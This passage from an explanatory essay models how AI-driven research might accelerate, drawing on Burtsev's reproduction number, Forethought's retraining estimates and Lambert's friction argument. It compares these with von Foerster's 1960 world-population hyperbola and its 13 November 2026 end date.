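Burtsev builds the generation time into the equation as a delay. He measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. Suppose a company makes one small extra improvement. The improved system makes later research more productive, but some of that gain is lost in testing and deployment, and the improvement has used up one of the easier ideas. Burtsev combines these effects in a reproduction number:

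R = χa/σ

Here a is the gain in research productivity per unit of capability, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives the development process, and σ is how much harder research becomes per unit of capability. The effects of the extra improvement multiply from one cycle to the next if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1, like cases in an epidemic.

How fast they multiply depends on two other numbers. One is the delay τ before an improvement speeds up research. The other is the rate s at which research is getting harder, which rises when companies do more research per year. The growth rate g of the extra improvement satisfies

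g + s = sRe^(−gτ)

The table gives the solution for R = 1.5 and a delay of six months.

| Rate s at which research gets harder, per year | Yearly growth of the extra improvement |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 10 | 97% |
| without limit | 125% |

In the top row, the loop already amplifies improvements substantially, but an extra improvement takes 15 years to double. Nobody would notice growth that slow on a graph of AI progress. Growth is also slow if R has only just passed 1. At R = 1.05 and s = 1, the extra improvement grows by about 3% a year.

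The bottom row gives the upper limit on growth. An improvement can multiply by R only once per cycle, so two cycles a year allow at most 1.5², or 2.25-fold, growth. In general, g cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, which is 0.81 here. More researchers or chips can bring a company closer to the limit, but they raise it only if they also strengthen the feedback or shorten the cycle. Cutting the delay to three months would raise the limit to about fivefold growth a year. Ord shows that an equation with a fixed delay cannot have an end date, however strong the feedback.

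In Burtsev's scenarios, amplification also ends by itself, because research gets harder without limit as capability nears the frontier of the current methods. He puts human-level AI halfway to that frontier and superintelligence at 80% of the way. Reaching them takes 24 and 96 years without feedback. In a scenario where R peaks at about 1.06 and falls back below 1 well before the halfway point, it takes 13 and 25 years. In the strongest scenario, it takes 4.5 and 5 years. These times are illustrations, since nobody has measured a, χ or σ, and Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to produce different kinds of curve. But they show that a short, weak period of amplification can bring later milestones forward by decades.

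One company's reproduction number can also be misleading. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8 on their own, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's improvements. Neither loop would sustain itself alone, but together they would sustain each other, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1.

### How long a cycle takes now

If the time needed to train and release a new model could not shrink, doubling times would soon reach a minimum measured in months, unless each generation brought a much larger gain than the last. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) puts the training run of a leading model at about three months and the gap between such models at one to two years. Releases have since come closer together. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 appeared about ten weeks apart, although an update does not have to involve training a model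 from scratch. Burtsev assumes a delay of half a year.

Forethought argues that training runs can get shorter, because a company can use part of its progress for speed. When training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. Forethought estimates, very roughly, that once AI does all the research, software must double five times to double the pace of software progress. Halving the training time takes one more doubling, so the pace of the whole cycle doubles after six doublings instead of five. The shrink ratio q rises from 0.87 to 0.89, and the end date is about 20% further away. Retraining matters more if the feedback is strong. If one doubling were enough to double the pace without retraining, the cycle would need two with it, so q would rise from 0.5 to 0.71 and the time remaining would double.

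The argument assumes that half the computation always takes half the time. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow progress much more if companies cannot spread a training run across enough chips. The assumption may be reasonable for a few halvings. Three would cut a 100-day run to less than two weeks. But an end date requires infinitely many halvings, and by Ord's theorem even one training step with a fixed minimum length would rule out an end date.

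The 20% figure is also based on the assumption that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Forethought built a spreadsheet model of a more abrupt case, in which AI takes over the research while training runs still last 100 days, and software efficiency suddenly starts doubling about once a month. The table gives the months from that point to the end date. The starting pace varies somewhat between rows.

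| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With runs of 30 days at first | With runs of 100 days at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | – | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining roughly triples the time if training runs initially take 100 days and doubles it if they take 30. The length of training runs just before full automation is therefore worth knowing, and it is easier to measure than the strength of the feedback. Forethought presents the model as a rough research note with tentative conclusions.

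Some improvements need no retraining. Developers can give an existing model better tools or instructions, or make it cheaper to run, and benefit almost immediately. Ord doubts that such short improvement loops could sustain an explosion on their own. An AI system might redesign the software around itself in seconds, but each of these loops changes only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so its gains would probably soon run out. At the other extreme, he expects a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology to take decades.

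### Two kinds of ceiling

A limit on capability itself would also end the shortening. Ord lists several possible limits. Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments to learn about the world. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have a maximum efficiency, and training data may contain too little about some subjects. An explosion could therefore stall far below the limits of intelligence.

How much warning the doublings give depends on the shape of the limit. The usual S-curve comes from multiplying an exponential growth rate by (1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. Applying the same factor to the power law gives

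growth rate = kA^ε(1 − A/K)

This rate rises until A reaches ε/(1 + ε) of the ceiling, then falls. At ε = 1 the turning point is half the ceiling, or one doubling below it. The turning point is 1.8 doublings below the ceiling at ε = 0.4 and 2.6 below at ε = 0.2. The doublings before the turning point look almost exactly like those of a model with no ceiling, even if capability rises a millionfold on the way.

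A limit that makes research gradually harder is easier to detect. In Forethought's simulation, where r falls with every doubling, the shrink ratio gradually rises until the simulation reaches its ceiling. A steady ratio is therefore evidence against a gradual limit, but little evidence for or against an abrupt one.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that friction usually bends accelerating growth in nature into an S-curve long before any end date. They add that nobody knows where this slowing would begin for AI research.

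### Lambert's friction

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that friction will come early. He accepts that AI systems are becoming central to AI research but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. (This depends on the scale, since a straight line on the Epoch index already represents exponential growth in effective compute.)

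He argues that automated research works best when there is one number to improve, such as a model's error on a test, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He recalls that people were very excited during his doctorate about AutoML, which tried to automate the design of AI models, but it never changed his job. He also expects large numbers of AI agents to repeat one another's work. A researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Finally, he says people will still decide which projects get expensive computing power.

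Lambert illustrates the problem of parallel work with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI can speed up 90% of a job without limit but not the rest, the whole job gets at most ten times as fast. To apply this to doublings, suppose the first takes 12 months, of which 1.2 months never shrink and the other 10.8 shrink by 30% with each doubling. The doublings then take 12, 8.8, 6.5, 4.9, 3.8, 3.0 and 2.5 months, and the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one rises from 0.73 at the second doubling to 0.82 at the seventh and 0.90 at the tenth. Applied to the first two doublings, the usual formula gives an end date in month 44. By then capability has doubled eight times and the doublings are still getting shorter, but they will never take less than 1.2 months.

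But friction does not always end an acceleration. In Burtsev's terms, a lossy loop is one with χ below 1. If the feedback would have an R of 3 without losses, it still has an R of 1.5 when half of every gain is lost. Duplicated work, the λ in Jones's equation, also slows the shortening without stopping it if r is above 1. Losses can end the shortening only if they grow as the number of AI researchers grows. Lambert claims they do, but he bases this on his experience of building models, not on measurements.

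The limit of one person with 300 agents would also disappear if AI systems could choose the tasks themselves. Lambert replies that the AI systems will face the same problem. The main disagreement is about managing complexity and finding new approaches. Lambert thinks these skills will remain scarce, while those who expect an explosion think AI systems will acquire them.

METR found that models at Anthropic have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, but this doesn't show which view is right. Lambert also expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, as companies used AI to improve every part of their work, but he expected no takeoff to follow. He would find it much harder to explain a second rise in pace that came from AI systems choosing research directions.

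### The end date of 13 November 2026

World population is a rare case in which researchers published an end date and the date has now passed. The hyperbola that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted in 1960 drew on 24 estimates:

population = 179 billion/(2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent corresponds to ε = 1.01 and a shrink ratio of 0.50, so each doubling takes almost exactly half as long as the one before. The curve typically missed the population estimates by about 7%, and the margin of error for the end date was five and a half years. The 13 November date was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday. The explanation for the curve was also a feedback loop, in which people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming the obstacles to its growth.

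The next table compares dates calculated from the formula with the usual estimates of when the population reached each level.

| World population | Date on the 1960 curve | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1838 | about 1804 |
| 2 billion | 1933 | about 1927 |
| 4 billion | 1980 | about 1974 |
| 8 billion | 2004 | 2022 |
| 16 billion | 2015 | – |

The world's population took about 123 years to grow from one billion to two, and 47 years to grow from two billion to four. In 1974, the two-doubling formula would have put the end date 29 years away, in 2003, but the next doubling took 48 years.

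The acceleration had ended long before this became obvious. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, but the population did not fall behind the curve until around 1993 because it had previously grown faster than the formula required. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the end date. By then the formula required growth of 3% a year, about twice the actual rate. The population level therefore appeared to confirm the forecast for 30 years after the mechanism had stopped working, although the growth rate had shown the change much earlier.

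This difference helps explain why researchers disagree about when the hyperbola failed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the divergence from the 1960s, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says it became evident from the late 1970s. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), Yakovenko fits a new hyperbola with an end date of 2030 and considers it good until 2000. That is generous, since his parameters give about 8.5 billion people for 2000, when there were 6.1 billion. He judges the fit on a plot of 1/population, where errors at high populations look small.

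Yakovenko also finds that the hyperbola applies only from about 1700. Growth before then follows a slower curve with an end date in the year 3130. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. This change brought the end date forward by about 1,100 years. The next change removed the end date, and neither change was visible in the data from before it.

The second change happened because growth had come from falling death rates, which could not fall forever. Newsbomb's *Ο κόσμος θα τελειώσει σε δύο εβδομάδες, Παρασκευή και 13* (2026), drawing on *Popular Science*, explains that medicine, sanitation and better food supplies allowed more children to survive. Families then began having fewer children, helped by contraception and the move to cities. The global birth rate is now less than half its 1960 level.

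Even if families had not become smaller, human generations are too long for the population to have become infinite by the end date. On the 1960 curve, the population reaches 16 billion in 2015, and all the remaining doublings fit into the next eleven and a half years. A girl born in 2015 would still have been a child at the end date, so people already alive in 2015 would have had to produce almost all of the infinite growth. Ord's theorem implies the same requirement for AI research, but AI generations, unlike human ones, can shrink by a large factor before reaching a limit.

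On 13 November 2026, there were about 8.3 billion people, while the formula had predicted 179 billion for a year earlier. Researchers still disagree about what follows the acceleration. Yakovenko predicts a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, a level that United Nations estimates have already reached. The UN projects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Newsbomb.
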